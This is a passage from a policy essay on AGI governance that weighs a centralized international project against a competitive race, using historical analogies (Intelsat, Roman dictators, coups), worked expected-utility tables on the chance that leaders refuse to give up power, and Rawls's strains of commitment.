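MacAskill's model for an interim project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built a satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States had 60.1% of the votes under the interim terms, in return for a commitment to renegotiate. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973, so a leading country can keep such a promise. The main reason to doubt that the leaders of an AGI project would do the same is that the project could give them the means to ignore every other member, which Intelsat never gave the United States.

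Rost's example from Rome involves more dangerous powers. In an emergency, a Roman dictator received full authority for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost attributes the office's success partly to a dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, who could punish him politically if he stayed in office. Where such conditions have weakened, leaders have tended to extend their emergency powers.

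Modern coups provide more evidence. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) reports an increase in "promissory" coups, whose leaders take power while promising to restore democracy. Its supplemental material lists 13 coups in democracies between 1991 and 2014 and classifies 11 of them as promissory. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) notes that recent military coups are likely to give way to elections within five years, but an election does not always return power to the public. Yahya Jammeh seized power in the Gambia in 1994, won an election two years later and ruled until 2017. Coup leaders also depend on soldiers, taxpayers and often foreign donors, who can put pressure on them, whereas a project with superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

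The invented figures from the earlier comparison show how much a broken promise would matter. A good future has a utility of 100, lasting tyranny 20 and extinction 0, and a race has an expected utility of 76. Suppose the parties accept a project on condition that it promises to hand power back once the danger has passed. If it were certain to keep that promise, it would have a 10% risk of extinction and the same 5% risk of tyranny as the race, leaving an 85% chance of a good future. Its expected utility would be (0.05 × 20) + (0.85 × 100) = 86.

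Now let *q* be the chance that the leaders keep their power instead, turning what would have been a good future into a lasting tyranny. This costs 80 units each time it happens, so

EU = 86 − (0.85 × 80 × *q*) = 86 − 68*q*

If tyranny has a utility of −50, the formula becomes 82.5 − 127.5*q*.

| Chance that the leaders keep power | Expected utility, tyranny at 20 | Expected utility, tyranny at −50 |
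|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86 | 82.5 |
| 5% | 82.6 | 76.1 |
| 10% | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| 15% | 75.8 | 63.4 |
| 25% | 69 | 50.6 |
| *Race, for comparison* | *76* | *72.5* |

The project is better than the race only if *q* is below about 15% when tyranny is valued at 20, or below about 8% when it is valued at −50. Buchak's rule, with the same cautious function as before, changes these limits by less than a percentage point. An agreed slowdown scored 82.75 and 75.75 in the earlier comparison, and the project would need about a 95% chance of keeping its promise to do better. The original project, with its 15% risk of tyranny, is equivalent to this one when *q* is about 12%.

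Leaders who stayed in power might govern decently. If life under them had a utility of 80, the project would be better than the race as long as *q* was below about 59%. But a defender who relies on this possibility is no longer defending the project the parties accepted, because they accepted it on the condition that it would return power.

The length of the interim period matters too. If the leaders had a 2% chance each year of making their rule permanent, the total chance would be 9.6% after five years and 14.9% after eight. Five years would be short enough if tyranny is valued at 20, but too long if it is valued at −50. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and it would probably rise as the project's systems improved. The parties would therefore want an early deadline, even though the organisers might need more time to make AGI safe.

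### Promises that people could not keep

Rawls also excludes some agreements because of what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties may not agree to principles they could keep only with great difficulty, and must be able to honour their agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, explains that this argument does not depend on maximin. Rawls uses it against utilitarianism. A person who accepted utilitarianism knowing she could not bear the losses it might impose on her would be agreeing in bad faith.

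Someone who accepted a centralized project but could not live under it if it became a tyranny would not have made a valid agreement, even if the project could force her to comply. *Strains of commitment* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that people must be able to support their society's principles willingly throughout their lives. If a society is stable only because of coercion, false beliefs and alienation, its members have not kept a commitment.

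Rawls was mainly concerned with people who do badly under an agreement, but good faith also matters for those who do well. A person behind the veil might turn out to chair the project's board. She would then have to give up more power than anyone has ever held, perhaps to people she considered foolish or dangerous. If she doubts she could do this, she cannot promise it in good faith. She should ask for terms that make the handover depend less on her self-restraint, such as a system that shuts down on a fixed date unless other people renew it.

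The strains of commitment do not determine whether people should choose a project or a race, because nobody could accept extinction either. They count most strongly against a project that relies on its leaders' promises when the parties could have chosen one that other people could stop.

### Nobody consented to a race either

The defenders' best reply is that every alternative has the same faults. The girl in Azerbaijan has not agreed to let competing companies endanger her, and nobody has offered to compensate her. The companies' executives also judge for themselves what risks other people should bear. MacAskill defends his unrepresentative coalition by comparing it with the realistic alternatives. If an objection also rules out all of those, it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

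This reply succeeds against anyone who rejects the project merely because it is imperfect and lacks consent. But it also requires defenders to compare a real race with the project that would actually be built, including the chance that its leaders keep their power. In the worked example, the project scores 10 points higher than the race if its leaders are certain to keep their promise to give up power. If there is a 25% chance that they break it, the project scores 7 points lower than the race.

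Companies in a race expose everyone to danger, including people who have not consented, but unlike a centralized project, they do not claim a right to stop other developers or to make the public obey. A race also leaves governments more room to change course, since they could still replace it with a slowdown or a better-designed project. They may lose that chance if one company wins the race or loses control of its system before anyone intervenes.

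Another alternative is to build nothing for now. Commenting on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad agreement that they could do so safely. Such a pact would also bind people who had not consented to it. Governments would still have to detect secret development, as they would under a single project, but they would not have to create an organisation stronger than all of them and then rely on its leaders to step down.
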